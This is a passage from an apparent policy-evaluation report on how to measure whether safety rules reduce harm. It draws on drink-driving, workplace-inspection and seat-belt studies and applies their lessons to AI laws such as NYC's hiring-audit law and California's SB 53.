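| Fatal and serious accidents | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.04 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.17) |

These ratios adjust for season, the underlying trend and the drivers' age, sex and neighbourhood. Scotland's accident rate did not change, while the rate in England and Wales fell by 6%. Single-vehicle accidents at night, which are more likely to involve alcohol, did not fall in Scotland either.

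The 7% relative rise is weak evidence that the lower limit caused accidents. It comes entirely from a 6% fall in England and Wales, where the law stayed the same. We don't know what caused that fall, and other unknown factors could have kept accidents level in Scotland. The data cover more than 200 weeks but only one country that changed its law, and the narrow interval probably doesn't allow for everything else that was different about Scotland in those two years.

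Two other teams reached similar conclusions. Cooper, Gehrsitz and McIntyre (2020), in *Drink, Death and Driving*, found no effect on accidents or deaths. Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, used data from 31 local authorities in Scotland and 347 in England and Wales. They tried three designs and found no effect with any, even on accidents known to involve alcohol. These results make it unlikely that researchers missed a large benefit because of their choice of method. But all three teams studied the same reduction in Scotland's limit, so their results aren't independent tests of lower limits.

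Haghpanahan and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the result is that the authorities did not enforce or publicise the new limit enough. Francesconi and James also found weak enforcement, and add that taxis and buses had not become cheaper or easier to find. An earlier study of 15 European countries also suggests that enforcement matters. Limits of 0.05% or lower were associated with 7.4% fewer deaths per distance driven, but the figure fell to 4.3% and was no longer significant after adjusting for random breath tests.

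American campaigners now want a 0.05% limit. AAA (2025), the motoring organisation, estimates this would save about 1,363 lives a year if every state adopted it. Scotland's experience suggests that such estimates are too optimistic unless the police enforce the new limit.

### How growing effects mislead the standard regression

The equation Dee used has another weakness, which economists understood clearly only in the late 2010s, after most of the drink-driving studies were done. It compares states that adopt the law later with states that already have it. This causes no problem if the law's effect is immediate and constant, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time.

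Suppose two states adopt the same chatbot rule a year apart. Without the rule, both would have stayed at 10 harmful events per million conversations. In each state, the rule prevents 2 of those 10 events in its first year and 6 in its second, as companies get better at complying.

| Harmful events per million conversations | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, rule from year 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
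| State B, rule from year 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With two states and three years, the standard regression gives the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, state A's rate falls by 2 while state B's stays the same, so the estimate is −2, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, B adopts the rule and its rate falls by 2, but A's rate falls by 4 because its rule is becoming more effective. The regression assumes that B's rate would also have fallen by 4 without the rule, so the estimate is −2 − (−4) = +2.

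The average of −2 and +2 is zero, so the regression shows no effect, even though the rule reduced harm in both states in every year it was in force, by an average of 3.3 events. If A's rate had fallen to 3 in the last year, the regression would have shown the rule increasing harm.

If the effect fades, as it did after the French roadblock law, the regression overstates it instead. If A's rate goes from 10 to 8 and then back to 9, the second comparison becomes −2 − 1 = −3, and the regression gives −2.5 when the true average is −1.7.

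Miron and Tetelbaum's estimate for the states that adopted a drinking age of 21 after 1984 is vulnerable to this problem. All of those states had adopted it by the end of 1988, so after that the group included no state without the law. The estimate of zero may therefore partly reflect comparisons between later and earlier adopters.

### Newer estimators and synthetic control

Newer estimators avoid the problem by never using a state that already has the rule as a comparison. For each group of states that adopted in the same year g, the effect in a later year t is:

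effect(g, t) = (Y_g,t − Y_g,g−1) − (Y_C,t − Y_C,g−1)

Y_g is the average harm rate in the group, g−1 is the last year before its rule, and C is the set of states that still have no rule in year t. The researcher calculates this for every group and year, then averages the results, either overall or by how long the rule has been in force.

In the example, a third state that never adopts the rule and stays at 10 makes this possible. The estimates are −2 and −6 for State A and −2 for State B, and their average is the correct −3.3. The standard regression on the same three states gives −2, because it puts no weight on A's second year. Without the third state, the new method could estimate the effect only for A's first year. The newer methods can't make up for missing comparison states, and they still depend on parallel trends.

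The estimates for later years after adoption also depend on fewer states. Freeman reports that Daniel Eisenberg found signs that 0.08% laws took up to six years to have their full effect, but that this result relied heavily on the seven states that adopted them between 1983 and 1993. An effect can therefore appear to grow partly because the average covers different states.

Synthetic control is useful when only one place adopts a rule and no single neighbour resembles it. The researcher takes a weighted average of several places without the rule, with weights chosen so that the average matches the adopter's record before the rule. Suppose the adopter had 8, 9 and 10 harmful events per million conversations in the three years before the rule. State X stayed at 6, while State Y went from 11 to 13.5 to 16. Neither is a good match, but 60% of X plus 40% of Y gives exactly 8, 9 and 10. If X is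 at 6 and Y at 18.5 the next year, the weighted average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 18.5 = 11. If the adopter's actual rate that year were 9, that would mean the rule prevented 2 events per million conversations.

The researcher tests whether a difference that large could be due to chance by repeating the calculation as if each of the other places had adopted the rule. With nine comparison places, the real adopter can at best rank first out of ten, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. The match is more convincing over ten years than over three, because a few data points are easy to fit by accident.

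Francesconi and James used synthetic control as one of their three tests in Scotland. Researchers have also used it to study AI products. Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares the countries over those weeks, and its synthetic control results agree with its main estimates. AI laws rarely take effect at such clearly separate times in otherwise similar markets.

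### One group of companies under three laws

State laws on frontier AI start at different times, but they offer a weak comparison because they cover largely the same few companies, which mostly sell the same models everywhere. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois are due a year later. When New York's law starts, its residents will already have been using models covered by California's law for a year.

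Suppose researchers measured the harm rates of five companies in each of the three states, which gives 15 records. If the correlation between one company's records in different states is 0.9, they contain about as much information as

15 ÷ (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.9) ≈ 5.4

independent records. Adding two states to California therefore adds almost nothing, and even the five companies are not fully independent, because they copy each other's methods and react to the same news.

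The later laws also mostly add to duties that the companies already have, much as most states lowered an existing alcohol limit of 0.10%. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, for example, could easily have no visible effect on harm even if the original duty to report had a large effect. If harm in New York stays level in January 2027, California's law may already have produced the benefit, or neither law may work. A standard regression would make this problem worse by using California as a comparison for New York while the effect of California's law might still be growing.

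Evaluators could instead use the date when each company changed its safeguards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) does something similar for software developers whose employer ordered them to double their output with AI. It lines up their records by the month each developer began using AI, because lining them up by the date of the order would make sudden individual gains look like a gradual rise. But this measures the effect of using AI, not the effect of the order. Similarly, lining up companies by when they adopted a safeguard would show whether the safeguard worked, but evaluators would still have to find out which companies adopted it because of the law.

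### Deepfake and chatbot laws

State laws against deepfakes offer much more real variation. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate is subject to the law where they live, so a law could deter people in one state even though the same software is available in every state. Many states have also acted at different times. *US States Struggle to Define Deepfakes and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) reports that 21 states had a law on intimate deepfakes of adults by September 2024. The other 29 were a possible comparison group.

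Researchers had only a short period in which to make this comparison. State legislatures adopted 64 more deepfake laws in 2025 by 10 July, 42 of them on sexually explicit material, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025). In August, Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law of some kind (404 Media, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent, and it leaves related state laws in place (WashU Law, *Explicit Images*). Since the Act applies in every state, it will probably narrow the differences between them.

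An evaluator would first have to decide which laws to treat as the same. In a study of laws on sexual deepfakes, a state that restricts only election deepfakes belongs in the comparison group. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* reports that California and Illinois let victims sue, while Texas, New York and Minnesota impose criminal penalties. Treating these as one law would give an average effect that might not match the effect of any of them, as with the drinking age. Separating them would leave fewer states in each group.

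The other problems of the drink-driving studies would also apply here. States may legislate after a local scandal, when schools and parents are already paying more attention, and some passed several laws at once. Police records would be a poor measure because officers had no reason to record these cases before they became crimes. A better measure would be a yearly survey that asks teenagers in every state the same questions, starting before most of the laws passed.

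Companion chatbot laws fall between deepfake laws and frontier laws in how well they suit this comparison. A company could show extra warnings or block some conversations only in states that require it, but it may offer one version nationwide if that is cheaper. Users in every state would then get the same product despite different laws, so the evaluator should first test the product from several states.

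*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, which studies state laws and candidates' use of AI-generated content, is the closest equivalent so far to the drink-driving studies. It runs the comparison separately for federal, state and municipal elections, and its margins of error allow for candidates in the same state having similar results. But its model has the same structure as Dee's equation, so it has the same weakness. If campaigns take a few elections to adapt to a law, early adopters will distort the estimates for later ones. Comparing regulated candidates only with those in states that still have no law would avoid this, as long as enough of those states remain.

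## Randomised inspections and phased introduction

States that pass a safety law early usually differ from states that wait, and researchers can adjust for only some of the differences. A regulator can avoid this problem by choosing firms by lottery. If the lottery is large enough, the chosen firms and the rest will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a later difference in harm is probably due to whatever the chosen firms received.

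Governments can use lotteries to study a rule without permanently exempting any firm from it. A regulator that can't inspect every firm can choose at random which ones to visit, while the others still have to obey the rule. It can also randomly assign some firms to audits every year and others to audits every three years. When a new duty begins, a legislature can randomise the order in which firms become subject to it.

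Suppose a law on AI hiring software covers 900 employers. A lottery decides when the law starts to apply to each one, with 300 starting in January, 300 in July and the last 300 the following January.

| Wrongful rejections per 1,000 applications | Before the law | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in January | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Starts in July | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Starts the following January | 10 | 10 | 9 |

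Wrongful rejections by the employers still waiting in the second half of the year fell from 10 to 9, perhaps because the software got better for everyone. Compared with employers still waiting, each of the first two groups had 2 fewer wrongful rejections in its first six months under the law, and the January group had 3 fewer in its second six months. After the following January, no employers are still waiting, so the lottery can't show whether the effect lasts. The estimate will also be too small if waiting employers prepare early, or too large if they put off improvements they would otherwise have made.

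### Workplace inspections in California

The best-known evidence on random inspections comes from workplace safety. Inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, and injuries tend to fall after a bad spell even without an inspection. In *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis*, the US Department of Labor reviewed 27 studies of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts, and gave none of them its top rating for causal evidence.

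In 1993, California required Cal/OSHA, its workplace safety agency, to choose some inspections at random. The mandate was intended to improve compliance, not as an experiment, according to the Harvard Business School release *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012). Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used it as an experiment in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*. They studied 409 firms that Cal/OSHA had randomly selected for inspection between 1996 and 2006, all single-site firms in hazardous industries with at least ten employees. They matched each to an uninspected firm in the same industry and region, choosing the one closest in number of employees when several qualified.

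Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the matched ones, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. Both results were statistically significant, and the improvement lasted for at least four years.

The dollar estimates are less reliable than the percentages. The Harvard release gave an average saving of $355,000 per firm. A month later, Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that it was roughly $230,000, using a newer estimate of what injuries cost. Most of each figure comes from assumptions about lost production and wages. Compensation costs averaged about $25,000 a year per firm, so a 26% fall directly saves about $6,600 a year.

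Levine and his co-authors also detected no harm to the firms' business, but they could not rule it out. The 95% interval for sales ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

Inspections can change how many injuries a firm records. OSHA requires firms to keep injury logs, and inspectors often find gaps and order firms to fill them. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the logs, because inspections don't change a firm's incentives to record claims.

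They also looked separately at claims below and above $2,000, and found savings in both. If inspections had merely discouraged people from claiming for minor injuries, the savings should have been mainly in the smaller claims. This is good evidence against a change in reporting, though a change that affected claims of every size equally would produce the same result.

The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms for inspection, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. Better record-keeping by the agency could have prevented this weakness. The comparison group may include firms that were drawn but that inspectors chose not to visit. For this reason, the US Department of Labor treats the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, so the bias is probably small.

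Malone (2012), in *Study: Safety Inspections Don’t Hurt Businesses*, reported a broader objection from an official at the National Association of Manufacturers. He said that the researchers should have asked whether the regulations make workplaces safer, since firms would already have paid to comply before any inspector arrived. He was right that the study tests enforcement and not the rules themselves. Levine replied that enforcing useless rules would not have reduced injuries. The study is therefore evidence about the rules that firms began to follow because of an inspection, but not about those they were already following. It also can't measure how much the threat of an inspection improved safety at firms that were never inspected.

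### The federal lottery

OSHA ran a larger lottery. Each year it listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and workplaces did not know they were on the list until then.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected (p = 0.07).

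The 3% is the effect of being chosen for inspection, and inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces. Dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 4% for those they visited. But inspectors also visited 24% of the other workplaces in later years. A rough correction for both is 3 ÷ (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The estimates range from 3% to 9% depending on whether they measure the effect of being chosen or of being inspected, and over what period.

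An evaluator should start by comparing all the firms drawn for inspection with all those not drawn, whether or not they were actually inspected. Inspectors may skip firms that are hard to reach or that they expect to be safe, so comparing only the firms they visited with the rest would bring back the bias that the lottery removed.

The federal study had to use injuries that employers reported to OSHA. As Johnson and colleagues explain in an appendix, an inspection could raise the number of reported injuries by improving record-keeping, or lower it if employers hide injuries to avoid another visit. They therefore concentrated on injuries that kept people off work, which employers record more reliably. They also ran the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, which excluded about 7% of the workplaces chosen for inspection and 4% of the others. This check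 is imperfect because inspections lead to citations, so it removes more of the workplaces chosen for inspection.

Both lotteries suggest a smaller benefit than the wider literature does. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pools 12 studies and estimates a 25% reduction in injury risk, but the interval runs from 3% to 43%, and the studies' results vary far more than chance can explain.

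### Police patrols in Queensland

Police in the Australian state of Queensland used random numbers to schedule traffic patrols, in a programme called Random Road Watch. Leggett's *Using Police Enforcement to Prevent Road Crashes* describes how each police station divided its routes into sections of one to five kilometres and the hours from 6 a.m. to midnight into two-hour blocks. A computer then randomly chose which section a marked car would visit and when. The police hoped that drivers would come to expect a patrol somewhere on the road each day without knowing where.

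*Evaluation of the Queensland Random Road Watch Program* (Newstead, Cameron and Leggett, 1999) estimated that the program reduced crashes by 11% overall. Outside Brisbane, fatal crashes fell by 31%, and the reduction reached 33% in the third year. Results for Brisbane were mostly inconclusive.

The lottery set the time and road section of each patrol, but it did not determine which routes joined the programme, so the evaluation was not a randomised trial. The journal version, *The crash reduction effectiveness of a network-wide traffic police deployment system* (2001), calls the design quasi-experimental. If the programme's roads were already improving faster than others, that would look like an effect of the patrols, and possibly one that grew each year. Officers could swap their allotted times, and in the first year they made only 70% of the scheduled visits. Leggett was also a director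 at the state transport department, which sponsored the evaluation.

Comparing road sections during the blocks when they were patrolled with the same sections when they were not would probably have missed most of the benefit. In an earlier Texas trial that inspired the programme, one parked police car slowed traffic over an average of 22 kilometres, so a patrol on one section would also protect neighbouring sections. To measure the whole effect, Queensland would have had to choose entire routes or police stations by lottery.

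### Drivers who learn where the police are

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a trial of drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, randomised by police station. Some stations had no checkpoints, some always used the road best suited to catching drunk drivers, and some rotated at random among three roads. A separate draw set the number of checkpoints at one, two or three a week.

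Night-time accidents fell by about 17% and night-time deaths by about 25%, mainly because of the rotating checkpoints. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Although they were on the best road for catching drunk drivers, after two weeks they were catching slightly fewer than the rotating ones. Duflo and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned to take another route.

Companies could game a predictable audit by preparing a tidy set of documents for the week the auditor comes. A random date makes this harder, but exempting firms from the lottery after an inspection can create another problem. OSHA removed workplaces from its list for two or three years after a full inspection, and a firm that knows it won't be visited again during that time has less reason to keep up its standards. Returning every firm to the lottery immediately would fix this, though inspectors would sometimes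 visit the same firm twice in a row.

### Fairness and legality

Firms may object that the law should treat them alike, and that under a lottery the regulator inspects one firm but not its competitor. But if the regulator can't inspect every firm, some will go uninspected however it chooses, and a lottery at least gives each the same chance. The case for a lottery is much weaker when the regulator has enough staff to inspect every firm, because leaving some out for the sake of an evaluation then exposes workers or customers to a danger the regulator could have reduced.

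Random inspections also miss chances to prevent harm when some firms are more dangerous than others. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits would prevent the most. But they needed data from OSHA's randomised inspections to identify those workplaces. A sensible compromise is to send most inspectors where the risk seems highest and assign a fixed share of visits at random.

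The law may favour choosing firms to inspect by lottery. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the US Supreme Court held that OSHA needed a warrant to inspect a business that refused entry, but could get one by showing that it had selected the business under a neutral general plan. A draw with published rules fits that description well, because no official can use it to single out a firm. Phased introduction is legally harder, because a regulator can usually decide whom to inspect, but only the legislature can decide that a duty binds some firms a year before others.

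EU legislators could have applied the high-risk AI duties to groups of companies in random order once the missing technical standards were ready, instead of postponing the duties for every stand-alone system.

### Random audits of AI companies

A lottery among frontier developers would reveal very little. If a regulator draws two out of five for a special audit, there are only ten possible pairs. Even if the audited pair went on to have the best safety records of the five, that result would occur one time in ten by chance.

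Illinois law requires every large developer to have an audit each year from 2028, so an experiment there could vary only the depth, timing or topic of the audits. Early research on OSHA used differences in timing, comparing firms inspected in March or April with firms inspected in November or December. One study found a 16% lower injury rate among the early group in 1973 but no significant difference in 1974. The method stopped being reliable when OSHA began visiting riskier firms earlier in the year. Randomising audit dates would solve that problem, but the method could still only detect effects that appear within months.

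Varying the topic seems more promising. The state could give each developer the standard audit plus a deeper audit of one area chosen by lot, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. With six developers and three areas, six of the 18 combinations would get a deep audit each year. An evaluator could then check whether safeguards improved more in those six than in the other 12. The same outside testers would have to examine all 18 without knowing which had received a deep audit, because deep audits will find more faults even where safeguards are no worse. Even so, the result would show only what extra depth adds to an ordinary audit, and developers might take staff from other areas to prepare for the deep audit.

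Far more companies use AI than build frontier models. Regulators could randomly select employers with hiring software, banks with credit-scoring systems or individual products for audits. For hiring software, evaluators could send test applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name to both audited and unaudited employers. The employers' responses, like the compensation claims in California, would measure harm without relying on records that the audit might change.

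But many of those employers will use the same software, so a fix made after one audit will also reach unaudited employers. The regulator should then randomly select suppliers or products instead, though this leaves fewer units to compare (only 40 if 2,000 employers use 40 products). Randomly selecting individual model releases also allows spillover, because a developer will apply what it learned from one audit to its next release.

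A regulator could also measure the effect of the threat of an audit, which the California study could not. It could divide companies at random into two groups, tell one group that each company has a 5% chance of an audit this year and the other that the chance is 30%, and then compare the two groups.

| Harmful decisions per 1,000 | 5% chance of an audit | 30% chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies not audited | 10.0 | 9.2 |
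| Companies audited | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Among companies that were not audited, those with a higher chance of an audit made 0.8 fewer harmful decisions per 1,000, which is the effect of the greater threat. Within each group, being audited prevented another 1.2 per 1,000. A regulator with enough auditors for only a small share of companies would need both figures, because most companies would face the threat of an audit without being audited.

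## Measures of compliance and behaviour

A safety rule can reduce harm only by changing what people or companies do, and researchers can often see that change long before they can detect any effect on harm. Governments are therefore tempted to judge a rule by an intermediate measure, which is something observable that comes between the rule and the harm, such as seat-belt use or the number of published audits.

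To use such a measure, an evaluator needs evidence that the rule changed the conduct and separate evidence that the change in conduct reduced harm. If both are true,

harm prevented = change in conduct caused by the rule × harm prevented per unit of that change

A rule can fail because firms ignore it, or because its requirements do no good even when every firm obeys them. Stricter enforcement might help in the first case but would only add costs in the second.

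### Seat-belt laws and seat-belt use

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) estimated both steps for the American states from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire adopted a belt law in that period. Most of its figures for belt use came from observers who watched the front seats of cars at sampled road junctions.

Seat belt laws with primary enforcement, which let the police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws with secondary enforcement, which let the police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, raised it by about 11. The size of the fine made no detectable difference.

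Seat belt use rose as soon as a belt law took effect and stayed higher. Four states repealed their laws and reinstated them within two years, and belt use there fell sharply and then recovered. Few other causes would have stopped and restarted at the same times as the laws. Because the rise was immediate and lasting, it is also safer to compare states that adopted laws at different times. Such comparisons can mislead when a law's effect grows over time.

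The effect of seat belts on deaths is harder to estimate because people choose whether to wear one, and they are more likely to do so when driving is dangerous. In a simple comparison between states, higher belt use was associated with more deaths per mile among people in cars. Comparing each state with its own past reversed that result, but some bias probably remained, since a state may promote belt use because deaths are rising.

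Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using the laws as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the conduct but has no other connection with the harm. A driver who buckles up because the legislature acted is not reacting to a dangerous road. The method therefore uses only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. In its simplest form,

deaths prevented per point of belt use = fall in deaths under the law ÷ rise in belt use under the law

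Under secondary enforcement, belt use was 11.2 percentage points higher and there were 0.07 fewer deaths of car occupants per 100 million miles, or about 0.006 fewer for each percentage point. Under primary enforcement, belt use was 21.9 points higher and there were 0.12 fewer deaths over the same distance, or about 0.005 fewer for each point. The full model, which uses both kinds of law, gives 0.0052. Nationally, that meant 136 lives saved a year for each point.

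Without the instrument, the estimate was about half as large. In a related version of the model, Cohen and Einav attributed roughly half of the gap to errors in the belt-use figures and the rest to people wearing belts in response to danger. Random errors in measuring conduct make the effect of that conduct on harm look smaller than it is, and measures of what AI companies do will probably contain a lot of error.

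The method is valid only if the timing of the laws had nothing to do with other causes of road deaths. Cohen and Einav argued that politics decided the timing, since opponents mostly objected on grounds of individual rights and discriminatory policing. They also tested for a rise or fall in deaths before the laws and found no sign of one. The method also requires that the laws affected deaths only through belt use. That is less certain, because a state might pass a belt law during a general safety campaign that also made people drive more carefully. The estimated effect of belts would then include lives that the campaign saved.

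Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to the government's target of 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below NHTSA's official estimate of 5,536. They traced the difference to NHTSA's use of figures for drivers in fatal crashes, who wear belts at a different rate from drivers observed on the road.

They found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, although Peltzman's argument about careless driving predicts one. But in the main version of the model, the central estimate is a small increase that would offset about 13% of the lives saved in cars. The 95% interval runs from a small decrease in these deaths to an increase that would offset about 40% of the lives saved.

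In another version of the model, laws with primary enforcement were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars, a result that remains unexplained. Cohen and Einav thought something other than belt use must have caused the increase. If so, the same cause may also have affected people in cars, in which case the second assumption would be wrong.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

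American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that ratio.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 students to look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, but the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law.

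The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this themselves, so two with identical software can have different duties. An employer with nothing on its website might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where nothing is found and the reason is unclear.

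Researchers don't know how many employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did. Researchers could calculate the rate if a law required every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it used a covered tool.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Some employers still published bad results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

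Those audits are a poor measure of bias even when the employer has obeyed the law. Some auditors used invented applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data, and scored them at random. With enough of them, random scores will make any tool look fair. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool treated applicants to the company that posted the audit.

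In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked the information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

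Official findings on compliance were no more reliable. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a State Comptroller's audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The city's count was far too low, though these figures don't show what share of the companies broke the law, because some may have had more than one problem.

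The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner who wants to enforce the law on algorithmic decisions more aggressively. Recorded violations may well rise as a result, even if employers behave better. An evaluator could check whether behaviour has improved by having the same reviewers apply the same test to audits from each year, if copies survive. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous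 one.

Even perfect compliance figures would not show whether the law had reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, which could help. But a study limited to employees would miss applicants whom a biased tool had rejected.

### Compliance with SB 53

Compliance with California's SB 53 is hard to measure because the state lets the largest developers write most of the commitments in the safety frameworks they must publish and follow. It is easy to check whether a developer has published a framework. Anthropic has, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The two main disputes so far have been about whether a company followed its framework, which is much harder to check.

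In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own policy required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said it believed this one could not. The company also called the policy's wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026).

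The Midas Project made a further allegation in September, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had committed in its new framework to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

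OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project answered that this policy contains no assessment of loss of control.

The published reports omit the tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers privately and applied the matching safeguards, which would matter more for harm. The state could use its legal powers to find out. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The subpoena is not evidence that the state agrees with the Midas Project about the tiers.

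The dispute also raises the question of which document to study. OpenAI describes the framework it wrote for the law as a governance document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", but told Nolan and Forlini that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. An evaluator who followed only the first document could miss changes in the policy OpenAI uses to decide how it releases models.

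Counting broken promises would be a bad way to compare developers. Suppose one developer promises 20 safety tests for each model and completes 18, while another promises five and completes all five. The second has the better record, although the first completed more than three times as many tests. A developer could also improve its record by deleting a promise. It would be better to count the same things at every company, such as the hours that outside testers spent on a model before its release or the days it took to fix a serious flaw.

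High compliance may not reflect any change in conduct. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent" and not verified compliance. That is a little harsh, because outsiders can check a company's published commitments, as the Midas Project did, although they can check only what the company makes visible.

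A developer can also obey the reporting rules and still have a serious incident, since the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold.

### When conduct can stand in for harm

Belt use is a good intermediate measure because separate evidence connects it with survival. According to a survey of laboratory research that Cohen and Einav cite, belts can prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. A researcher could have used that figure and data on belt use to predict a belt law's effect on deaths before anyone had counted them.

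If a share u of people wear belts, and belts prevent a share b of deaths, the death rate is proportional to 1 − ub. Belt use averaged 30% in Cohen and Einav's data where there was no law. With b at 0.45, a rise to 41% takes the result from 0.865 to 0.816, a fall of about 6%. The same calculation for the whole range of laboratory estimates gives these predictions, next to the effects that Cohen and Einav estimated directly from deaths:

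| Type of law | Rise in belt use | Predicted fall in occupant deaths | Estimated fall in occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary enforcement | 11 points | 5 to 6.5% | 4% |
| Primary enforcement | 22 points | 10 to 13% | 6% |

The predicted effect was close to the estimate for the weaker laws and about twice the estimate for the stronger ones. Some of the gap may be chance, since the 95% interval for primary enforcement reaches almost 10%. Dangerous drivers' reluctance to wear belts could also explain some of it, although Cohen and Einav tested for this and found no sign of it. Even with good laboratory evidence, a prediction based on conduct could be wrong by a factor of two.

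A correlation between conduct and harm can't replace that kind of evidence. A regulator who trusted the simple comparison between states would have concluded that seat belts were dangerous. AI data could mislead in the same way if the companies with the most dangerous models publish the most detailed frameworks. Detailed frameworks would then be correlated with more incidents even if they reduce harm.

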